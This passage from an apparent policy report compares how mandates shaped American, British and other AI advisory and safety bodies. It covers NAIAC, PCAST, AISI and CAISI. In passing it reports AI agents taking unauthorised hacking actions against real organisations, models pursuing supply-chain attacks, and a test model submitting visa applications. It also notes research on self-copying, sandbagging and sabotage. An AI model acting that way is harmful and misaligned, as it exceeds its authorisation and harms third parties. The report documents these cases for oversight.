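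This is good evidence that asking about danger does not always produce an alarming answer. It is weaker evidence about bodies set up to examine risk. The science office advises on subjects as varied as floods and ageing, so it would still exist if it had found frontier AI harmless, while the taskforce might not.

The International AI Safety Report is a better test, since its whole purpose is to assess these dangers. It organises its summary around an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The summary therefore does more than sound the alarm, because it includes the risk of acting too early. The European expert group went further and, because of doubts about long-term risk, cut its text on the subject to a paragraph and a footnote.

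These bodies may be restrained for reasons other than honesty about the evidence. California's working group recommended disclosure where SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties, but it was working for Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the bill, so its moderation may reflect his views as much as the science. Bengio's report is cautious partly because governments with opposing policies sponsor it. None of these bodies concluded that its subject did not deserve attention. They questioned how likely a disaster was, or which remedy would help, and asked for more testing, disclosure or another assessment. A mandate to study risk seems to determine a body's topic much more than its conclusions.

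Developers run their own tests, which now provide some outside check on the risk bodies' findings on some of the most serious questions. This weakens the sceptics' strongest remaining argument, that nobody outside those bodies can check them. The companies that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 paid for them, and had strong commercial reasons to find their models harmless. The science office's warning applies to these companies too, since a company can also profit from a reputation for building something powerful. But that motive would explain dramatic statements better than a product that refuses some customers' requests.

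## What happens to advice when the government changes but the charter does not?

The growth and risk bodies differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their mandates. The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a cleaner test because it wrote for two presidents under the same legal duties. In May 2024, under President Biden, it published findings on AI safety. In January 2025, it drafted a report for the incoming Trump administration.

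### Thirteen duties that a president cannot rewrite

The committee's current charter dates from September 2024, four months after the safety findings, so the findings and the January draft fall under different versions of the charter. This matters little, because the committee's thirteen duties come from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a president would need Congress to change them. NIST, the agency that hosts the committee, copied the duties into the charter, and the committee reprinted them in its January draft.

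The charter labels the committee's duties a to m. Duty a covers competitiveness, c covers the state of the science, including general AI, and j includes safety. Duty h is to judge whether the government's strategic plan is helping to keep the country ahead. Four duties (b, f, g and i) concern how the national AI programme set up by the Act is run, including how it divides its money. The rest cover workers (d), government services (e), research with allies (k), legal accountability (l) and the country's different regions (m).

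The Act also provided for a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement. Its list of topics is the only one in the charter that starts with a harm. The first topic is bias, including whether police use of facial recognition needs more oversight.

From this text alone, one would expect the committee to write mostly about leadership and jobs, discuss safety briefly, and report on general AI, whoever was president.

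### What the committee found in 2024

In March 2024 NAIAC heard two panels of experts on AI safety. Fifteen people from universities, AI companies, civil society and government contributed. The committee's main conclusion, in *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), is that safety covers far more than the most advanced models.

The committee compared AI with other kinds of engineering. Investigators found that organisational and bureaucratic failures, as well as technical faults, contributed to the Quebec Bridge collapse, Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. AI can also be unsafe with or without a technical fault. A self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians has made a technical error, but a language model that helps a criminal write convincing phishing emails may be working perfectly. Testing the model by itself would catch the first problem more easily than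 the second. The committee cited an estimate that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what a system could do, not at its effects on users and society.

The committee dealt with catastrophic risk briefly. It listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among those that safety researchers try to anticipate, and noted a dispute over how much advanced or openly released models add to them. Relying on two witnesses, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, it wrote that the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative". It did not conclude that the government could ignore such risks. It was arguing for more research, and pointed out that safety accounted for only 2% of the world's AI studies.

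The first recommendation was that the US AI Safety Institute set testing standards for near-term and long-term risks, and for simple automated systems as well as frontier models. The second was that the government provide substantial funding for safety research through NIST, the institute and the agencies that pay for science and medicine.

This advice departed from the government's own focus and followed the charter only loosely. The Biden administration had created an institute focused on advanced AI, and its own advisers told it to look wider. Duty j covers only whether the national programme deals adequately with safety, but the committee advised on the whole field and made no argument from American competitiveness. It also left out general AI, the one subject related to loss of control that Congress had explicitly listed.

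### What it prepared for the next president

The stated purposes of the January 2025 draft, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*, were to suggest early steps toward "shared AI policy goals" that would further American competitiveness and leadership, and to start a conversation with the new officials. NAIAC wrote that it had developed the recommendations to "align with the administration's stated AI priorities", as well as with the priorities in the Act and its own work since 2022.

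The new administration had not yet stated many priorities, so the committee took them from Trump's first term. It cited three of Trump's executive orders from 2019 and 2020, all issued before ChatGPT was released, and did not mention Biden's. In effect, the committee aligned its advice with a guess at the new administration's priorities.

A long mandate gives advisers some choice over which duties to stress, and they can choose ones that suit the government they are advising. The committee summarised its thirteen duties as competitiveness, science, the workforce and governance, and observed that these matched four areas of emphasis from the first Trump administration. A different summary could have led with accountability for lawbreaking AI or progress toward general AI.

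The committee also tried to connect the new president with its founding law by writing that Trump had signed the Act in December 2019. Trump had actually vetoed the defence bill that contained it, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The committee had probably confused this bill with the previous year's defence act, but the mistake helped it link Trump to the law.

Most of the draft's ten focus areas concern the benefits of AI and who receives them: jobs, schools, health, science, and small businesses. The eighth, on governance, covers safety and opens with the claim that American leadership in AI innovation "requires advancing the science of AI safety and security". The committee asked the administration to publish testing guidelines for model security and to increase funding for NIST and the Safety Institute. It compared the institute's budget of about $10 million with the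 roughly $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years, and warned that the market would struggle if investors and users did not trust the technology.

| | May 2024 findings | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety | Ten policy areas, including governance |
| Main reason for safety work | Preventing harm to people | American leadership and market trust |
| Mass harm | Weapons dangers named, evidence "largely speculative" | Not named |
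| Safety Institute | A broad remit and substantial funding | More funding and more staff |
| Progress toward general AI | Not discussed | Only in the reprinted list of duties |

The committee still asked for money after the election, and it kept much of its other advice. It repeated three proposals from its first annual report, of May 2023: a task force on AI for small organisations, the international spread of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and a multilateral research institute. It recommended building on the AI Bill of Rights, a Biden-era document, and asked for continued work against bias. It also proposed a network of teams to respond to AI incidents around the world. The committee would have dropped some of these recommendations if it had only wanted to please the new government.

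The section on law enforcement changed more than the section on safety. Congress had asked for advice on how police use AI, starting with bias. In the draft, the committee used that section to discuss scams, stalking, blackmail and apps that produce fake nude images, and asked for a White House task force to combat them. These harms are real, but criminals cause them, and the draft no longer covered police use of facial recognition.

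The attention scale is of limited help here. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan was placed on the top step for supporting a safety institute, and by that generous standard both American documents belong there too. If a report must also name a mass harm, the May 2024 findings stay on the top step, since the committee asked the institute to set standards for long-term risks and frontier models, but the January draft falls to "absent". The stricter standard better describes what a new official would have learned from each document.

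### Why the two documents differ

The mandate cannot explain the difference, because it did not change. The date is an unlikely cause, since the documents were only eight months apart and the growing evidence about dangerous abilities should have led the committee to say more about them. Changes in membership are also a weak explanation. Ordinary turnover may have changed a few seats, but no Trump appointee could yet have joined.

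The remaining explanations are the change of government and the change of task. The task probably explains much of the lost detail, because a short report on ten subjects has less room for safety than a report devoted to it. It does not explain the new reason given for safety work, the choice of executive orders or the new meaning of "law enforcement". The committee could also have mentioned biological weapons in a few words, as an example when it wrote that the institute worked on risks to "national security, public safety, and individuals".

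The timing makes this a purer test of the government's influence than it first appears, because the new administration had not yet appointed a member, set an agenda or issued an instruction. Norwegian ministers steer their commissions through terms of reference and appointments, but here the members' expectations about who would read their advice next were enough to make the committee adjust.

The committee kept all its main safety requests, but by leaving out mass harm it dropped perhaps its best argument for a public institute. If the aim is to reassure investors, private auditors could do much of the testing. The case for a public institute is stronger for weapons, because those tests draw on secret knowledge that a government can share with its own staff but would hesitate to give to a contractor. The committee's approach is still defensible, because advisers who want an official to act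 will put their case in terms the official already accepts.

The new language does not seem to have secured NIST's funding. The president's fiscal year 2026 budget proposed cutting NIST by 43%, according to a letter to the White House from Foushee (2026), a member of Congress, and colleagues. Congress rejected the deepest cuts.

### What became of the committee

The committee's draft offered the new administration meetings and continued advice. Later events are harder to trace, but the legal position is fairly clear. The Act still requires the committee, and the current charter runs until September 2028 unless someone with the authority ends or renews it sooner. According to the hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee took evidence on Trump's AI strategy in January 2026 to help it prepare a bill renewing the Act. A renewal would give Congress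 a chance to rewrite the thirteen duties for the first time.

An administration can stop using such a committee without abolishing it. Members generally serve three-year terms, and the committee first met in May 2022, so its original members would have needed reappointment by spring 2025. If the Secretary of Commerce fills no seats and NIST calls no meeting, the law and the charter remain in force, but the president receives no advice from the committee. The charter's subcommittees may not advise the president or the secretary directly, so they cannot take the committee's place.

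In October 2026, the White House sought advice on AI risk from another body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

### A council founded on American leadership

Presidents create PCAST by executive order, and a new president can replace it. Trump did so on 23 January 2025, revoking the order under which Biden's council had worked. The Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* summarises the new council's aim as "charting a path forward for American leadership in science and technology". This competitiveness mandate resembles the first purpose in NAIAC's charter but lacks the second, which concerns trustworthy AI.

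The council may have up to 24 members, including the president's science adviser and the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. It advises on science, technology, education and innovation policy. This remit can include almost any question about AI, and it does not direct the council towards or away from AI's dangers.

The council was slow to start. In February 2026 Foushee and other members of Congress complained that there were no recent public records of its progress or even its membership. Five weeks later, fourteen months after the order, Trump named 13 members (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026).

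Biden's council had also worked on AI, but mainly as a tool for scientists. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that in April 2024 it considered for approval a report on how AI could supercharge research. NAIAC, a separate group of advisers, was finishing its safety findings at about the same time. In 2026 the White House asked PCAST to look at what might go wrong with AI, though with new members and under a new order.

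### The Super Intelligence Force and its 120 days

The request came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced in early October 2026. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. Congress did not create it, and it cannot make rules that bind companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group.

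The force followed an executive order and an accord with AI companies that the White House presented on 29 September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them at the event. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, described the task force's job in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* as ensuring American leadership in the global AI race and protecting the public's interests. On that description, its mandate is mixed. The charter, which the task force adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October, would be the proper basis for classifying the mandate, but public accounts mostly cover the meeting's decisions rather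 than the charter's text.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force has 120 days from adopting its charter, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. At the meeting, members also agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

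Together these areas come close to catastrophic risk, though the third is ambiguous. "Model control" could mean whether people can control a model or which people and companies control it, and its pairing with "accountability" fits either meaning. Judging by the force's early work, members seem to have had the first meaning at least partly in mind. One of its first cases concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" of such incidents, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a system for reporting them.

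The commission omits bias, jobs, privacy and the effects of ordinary automated systems. In 2024 NAIAC advised the government not to focus on one dimension of risk at the expense of the others. The Trump White House has chosen the dimension NAIAC considered speculative and left out most of those NAIAC considered well established. An advisory body that follows its instructions will therefore write more about mass harm in 2026 than NAIAC did in 2024, even though its founding text contains nothing about safety.

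The White House says no one discussed new laws or rules at the meeting. The council can still recommend some, but its members will know that the officials who requested the report weren't considering legislation at the time.

The order that created the council gave it a two-year term, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). It would have expired on 23 January 2027, almost three weeks before the force's deadline. A further order continued it in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so the council should still exist at that deadline.

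No report had appeared by 4 December 2026, fifty days into the window. The White House science office's news page listed no report from the council on AI risk, but this is weak evidence because the page's newest item was from 29 October. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), an opinion article published in December, also treated the force's assessment as unfinished.

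### What the council's report could show

The commission names the dangers, so the council's report will almost certainly score "mentioned" or higher on the attention scale. Readers will therefore learn little about the council from a high score, and more from what the council concludes and whom it asks to act.

If the council takes the dangers seriously and gives specific agencies work to do, such as requiring tests for help with biological weapons before a company releases a model, it would show that a mandate to promote national leadership does not stop advisers from addressing mass harm when their government asks about it. The warning about nuclear war from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is already some evidence of this. But the council's recommendations would not show that it would have raised the subject unprompted. Timing could also explain them, since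 almost any panel asked about AI in late 2026 would have more evidence of danger to consider than NAIAC had.

The council might instead describe the same dangers mainly as reasons to stay ahead of China, and recommend faster development. That would fit its purpose clause and the president's preferences equally well, and the president wrote the clause, chose the members and runs the White House that ordered the report. The result therefore could not show whether the mandate or the government had shaped the advice. NAIAC's history is a better test because Congress wrote its duties and the presidency then changed hands. PCAST rarely offers such a test because an incoming president can write a new order, as Trump did.

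A third possibility is that the council calls catastrophic risk speculative, as NAIAC did. In May 2024 that was a defensible summary of a young field. The council could still defend that view, but it would have to explain why developers have since paid for safeguards against biological misuse. If it didn't, its members' opinions or its leadership mandate would be a more likely cause of the view than the evidence.

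The council has no laboratory, so it will probably depend on the companies and the government's testing centre for much of that evidence. In November 2026 officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the council's sources answer to the same people who commissioned its report, agreement between the report and the administration will be harder to interpret.

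The White House might also publish nothing. A missed February deadline would mean little, since the 13 part-time advisers have only four months to cover three technical fields. If no report ever came out, that would suggest that control over publication matters more than the wording of any mandate. Biden's council considered its AI report in a livestreamed public meeting. If the current council does the same, outsiders can compare the text its members discussed with the text the White House releases.

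The most telling passages may be those on subjects the council was not asked about. Neither the executive order nor the commission includes a request for advice on job losses, biased decisions or a slower pace of development, so if members raise any of these, they will do so because they think the subject matters.

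## What changed when the British and American safety institutes got new mandates?

NAIAC kept its legal duties when the presidency changed hands, whereas ministers kept the British and American safety institutes running but changed their purpose. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI).

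Labour renamed the British institute seven months after taking office, and President Trump's commerce secretary renamed the American one less than five months after Trump took office. The models that both institutes test were also improving quickly. A difference in an institute's work after its renaming could therefore come from the new mandate, the new government or the better models.

### What British ministers added and dropped

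Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. Ten days later Kyle (2025) set out the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

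| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Renaming, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | To be tested | To be tested, with closer ties to defence scientists |
| Crime | Cybercrime, as one kind of misuse | A new team, run jointly with the Home Office |
| Bias and discrimination | To be tested | Left to other programmes |
| Freedom of speech | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Loss of control | One of four areas for testing | Missing from the announcement, raised in Kyle's letter |
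| Open models | In scope | In scope, "wherever they come from" |

Ministers gave up nothing by excluding free speech from the British institute's mandate, because its founding paper had never assigned it any work on the subject. They may have done so to reassure people who regard AI safety as a cover for censorship, a complaint the American commerce secretary made that June.

The British institute's new mandate removed bias from its work. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had promised to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Kyle wrote that the department would now deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of tools against discrimination. Such a programme can produce useful tools, but it does not examine powerful models before their release, so that part of the original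 plan seems to have lapsed.

The word "security" also changed meaning. In the founding paper it meant protecting AI systems from attackers, while "safety" covered almost any harm from AI, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen would be a safety problem. Kyle used "security" for national security and crime, so much of the institute's old safety work could continue under the new name.

Loss of control fitted the new mandate less comfortably. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute had set out to tackle it, but the Munich announcement did not mention it. Kyle did in his letter, writing that "we cannot afford to ignore" the risk that the models themselves might cause harm. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

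According to the government's page *AI Security Institute*, the institute's current mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The wording includes neither "safety" nor "security", and would allow work on almost any risk from advanced models, including bias. It also no longer mentions humanity, as the 2023 mission did. Judged by its stated mission, the British institute had a mandate to address risk before it was renamed and still has one.

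### What the British institute published before and after

The institute, still abbreviated AISI, announces its tools, findings and agreements on a blog. It published 25 posts between February 2024 and the renaming, or about two a month, and 72 from then until the end of October 2026, or between three and four a month.

| Main subject of the post | February 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
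|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including oversight and misalignment | 2 | 16 |
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 1 | 10 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Methods, agreements, several subjects at once, other news | 19 | 33 |
| All posts | 25 | 72 |

The sorting is based on titles and one-line summaries, and someone else might put a few posts in different rows. The last row also includes some work on dangerous abilities, such as the tests that AISI and its American counterpart ran together on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before those models were released.

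Even so, the share of posts on loss of control grew from 8% to 22%, a rise too large to blame on sorting. In spring 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without help. Later it released software for experiments on controlling AI agents, compared ten methods for catching a model that deliberately underperforms, and tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI behave as intended, chose its first 60 projects. By then, partners had brought the fund to £27 million.

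During a routine AISI test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its testing and, in October, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or suppliers the target trusts. In simulations that September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made such unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. AISI treated the incident as a failure of alignment as well as a lapse in its own security, whereas a body concerned only with criminals and hostile states could have treated it as a security lapse alone.

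Better models probably explain more of this growth than the new mandate does. The web version of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models succeeded at fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by 2025. Researchers learn little from testing whether a model could escape supervision if it can't finish an hour's programming. Cyber work follows the same pattern. The ten posts mainly about it since the renaming all appeared in 2026, a year after the minister made cyberattacks a headline concern. Models had begun to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

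Changes in the biology work are harder to judge. Only two posts published after the renaming are mainly about biology, both from October 2026. One reports that filtering the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard, but that further training by users may undo it. But publications are a poor guide to this work. AISI disclosed in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, that it had tested over 30 models since 2023 and had shared the results mainly inside government and with AI companies. Kyle's letter also described continuing work with defence scientists on dual-use science. The biology work evidently continued, but outsiders can't tell whether it grew.

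The blog supports the minister's claim about bias better than the founding paper does, since no title or summary from either period mentions bias or discrimination. The institute continued its broader work on society after the renaming, studying how chatbots persuade people, how they inform voters and how much they raise workers' productivity. In April 2025 it also announced 20 winners of a grant scheme that it had opened under its old name to fund research on AI's wider effects.

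Both early posts on loss of control date from Labour's first months in office, when the institute still had the name and mandate the Conservatives gave it. This helps to separate the effect of the new government from that of the new mandate. Labour evidently tolerated the work before it changed either, and the work continued afterwards.

### Staff, money and the move to the prime minister's office

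AISI had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, according to its progress report, and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By August 2026 its homepage listed more than 100 technical staff, according to veda.ng (2026), a personal website that compares safety institutes. The same site repeats an outside estimate from October 2024 that put AISI's budget at about £50 million a year. The growth in staff suggests that AISI kept the steady funding ministers had promised in 2023 after it was renamed.

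The British institute also worked more closely with companies. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models and signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it signed another with Microsoft, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. Ministers had announced a separate deal with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated that deal, mostly to find uses for Anthropic's models in public services, but anyone who read the two announcements as one would have thought that the institute itself had started promoting business.

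Ian Hogarth, who had led the 2023 taskforce, remained chair through the renaming, and Adam Beaumont became director in 2025. AISI's position in government did not change until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. Responsibility for AISI passed to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the new AI Taskforce.

The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the AI Taskforce the job of transforming public services and unlocking growth. Its chair, Lord Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser who reports directly to the prime minister. Ministers modelled the AI Taskforce on the Covid Vaccines Taskforce, a small unit with a powerful sponsor. The AI Taskforce also directs the government's overall AI strategy, which gives it more power than AISI, which works on risk a few doors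 away and has no formal say in strategy.

In September 2026 Jade Leung became the formal link between the two bodies. Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The appointment could give the taskforce early warning of AISI's test results. Its practical effect is uncertain, because Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI lost its chief technology officer, and the prime minister still needed a new AI adviser.

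So far the move has not visibly affected AISI's published work. The incident inquiry and the tests of GPT-6 Astra came after it, and both would be unwelcome to anyone trying to speed up adoption. But only three months have passed, and AISI will have planned much of the autumn's research before July.

### What the American commerce secretary changed

The US AI Safety Institute began as a technical office within NIST. Elizabeth Kelly was its first director (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024), and Paul Christiano, known for his research on AI alignment, was its head of AI safety. NIST's list of the institute's early work includes draft guidance to help developers "evaluate and mitigate risks", the joint tests with Britain, a consortium of outside organisations and the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes.

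In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with earlier policy. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had for years passed "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Yet US CAISI was to keep commercial systems secure by national security standards. In a comment for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory and described a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

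The new tasks keep much of the technical programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce told US CAISI to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for risks to national security. It remained part of NIST. But Lutnick added work that no safety institute needs in order to be one:

- assessing the AI systems of adversaries, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
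- looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

The last of these is a trade negotiator's job, and it gave the centre a mixed mandate, with a competitiveness aim alongside a risk aim. The British change included no such task. Kyle defended the institute as good for growth but gave it no growth work.

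Lutnick also narrowed the range of risks, telling US CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The six tasks don't mention bias, effects on society or loss of control. "Demonstrable" seems meant to exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't do so consistently, since biological misuse was included even though it was partly a forecast in 2025. AI agents have since attacked real organisations without orders, so a test for loss of control would now fit the wording.

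### American testing since the renaming

Work with American companies expanded under the new mandate. On 5 May 2026 US CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those the old institute had made with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the most harmful things a model can do. The agreements also allow testing on classified premises.

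US CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan, though NIST didn't disclose which terms had changed. It also had a new director, Chris Fall, and its leadership had turned over far more than its British partner's.

Budgets stayed small. According to veda.ng, a personal website citing a think tank's estimate, US CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, part of it a loan, compared with $10 million for the old institute, and the administration requested $27 million for 2027. These figures are weakly sourced, but if they are roughly right, the administration that removed "safety" from the office's name also proposed the largest budget it has had.

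Much of what US CAISI has published concerns Chinese models. It reported serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, and CAISI (2025) tested models for political bias by scoring how often their answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The American centre took up this kind of bias testing in the same year that its British partner renounced bias as a subject, and under a secretary who had just denounced censorship. The work closely matches the centre's new list of tasks, which includes finding evidence of malign foreign influence. It is the clearest example of work that resulted from the new mandate, or at least the policy behind it, and probably would not have been done under the old one.

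The government's attitude to testing then changed twice in five weeks, while the 2025 mandate remained in force. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements came a month after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that gave the cyber testing of frontier models largely to other agencies. The treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to build a classified process for this testing, and the NSA's director would decide when developers and researchers could see the results.

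Later that month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told US CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let publication resume. In his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued mostly on grounds of competition, saying that open findings help American researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese products.

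US CAISI was publishing again by 17 July, when NIST (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. An assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed a week later. Either officials had lifted the pause or they had never meant it to cover Chinese models. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how dangerous the strongest systems are, because those systems are American. The public has had to rely on Britain's AISI for named results on them. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

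The rules of testing have also become secret. The US administration finished the details of its voluntary cyber tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House official who confirmed this did not describe the measures or how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished the following month (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objected that nobody should have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

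Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions. But AISI avoids that problem by publishing scores and describing methods in general terms, which suggests that the American silence was a choice. US CAISI's mandate didn't require silence either. Lutnick had told the centre to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and the June order moved the most sensitive cyber work elsewhere without changing his list of tasks for the centre.

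### New words or narrower work?

Some observers took the new names calmly. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Hogarth claimed that the British institute had focused on security from the start. Diplomats were generally using the word "safety" less, and by 2026 even the international network of safety institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

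Others saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by UKAuthority, thought Britain was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'" and linked this to its refusal days earlier to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, worried that the partnership with defence scientists was a sign that the government would turn to using frontier AI in defence.

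The evidence from Britain better supports the calmer reading. Work on loss of control grew, research on society continued, and the institute had published very little on bias, the subject ministers removed. AI Now's objection concerns the military use of AI more than AI testing, and the 2023 paper had already promised to draw on defence expertise. Birtwhistle still had a point, because if someone had pressed AISI to work on discrimination in, say, 2026, its director could have cited the minister's decision to exclude it. When a founding document lists bias, critics can cite it if the institute neglects the subject.

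The American evidence mostly supports the critics. Lutnick's list narrowed the risks to those involving security, and US CAISI's publications focused more on China. But closed tests of American models also increased, and US CAISI, with five company agreements, was better placed to find a dangerous model than the Safety Institute had been with two. Only the government and the companies know whether those tests check for deception or self-copying.

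The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a more direct check on whether the two mandates affect what testers find. UK AISI and US CAISI gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

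Both governments endorsed the same results, although the British government had asked its institute to keep the public safe and the American government had also asked for help in a technological race. It is easier for them to agree about a Chinese model than about an American one, and a mandate has little influence on a count of completed steps. The mandates could more easily have influenced the choice of model, and a comparison showing China behind the United States suited the American institute's assigned tasks particularly well.

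## What do safety institutes do when their mandate also covers innovation?

The American centre acquired its competitiveness aim in 2025, after more than a year as a safety institute. Many of the governments that followed Britain and the United States in creating institutes combined safety with growth from the start. Some wrote both aims into the institute's task. Others limited the task to risk but placed the institute in an industry department or a programme for building up the national AI sector. Those cases help to show whether an institute's work follows its stated task or the organisation that houses it.

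### Eight bodies with two aims

CFG, a Brussels think tank, compared the early institutes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (about September 2024). It said that bodies with a wide scope, such as the EU AI Office and Singapore's institute, have to "balance safety with competing interests" such as innovation and adoption. The table combines CFG's funding figures with later announcements.

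| Body | Host | Purpose | Funding | Characteristic work | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the industry ministry | Methods and standards for evaluating safety, within a policy of promoting AI | Unclear in 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | Mentioned |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | State electronics laboratory | Reduce AI risks and so help Korean firms compete | Unclear | Joint tests of AI agents | Mentioned |
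| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University research centre | Research on trustworthy AI | S$50 million in 2022 | *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities | Analysed |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, a growth programme | Protect Indians from harm by AI | ₹20.46 crore for its part of the mission | Grants for tools against bias and deepfakes | Absent from project themes, analysed in national guidelines |
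| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million over five years | Grants for outside research | Mentioned |
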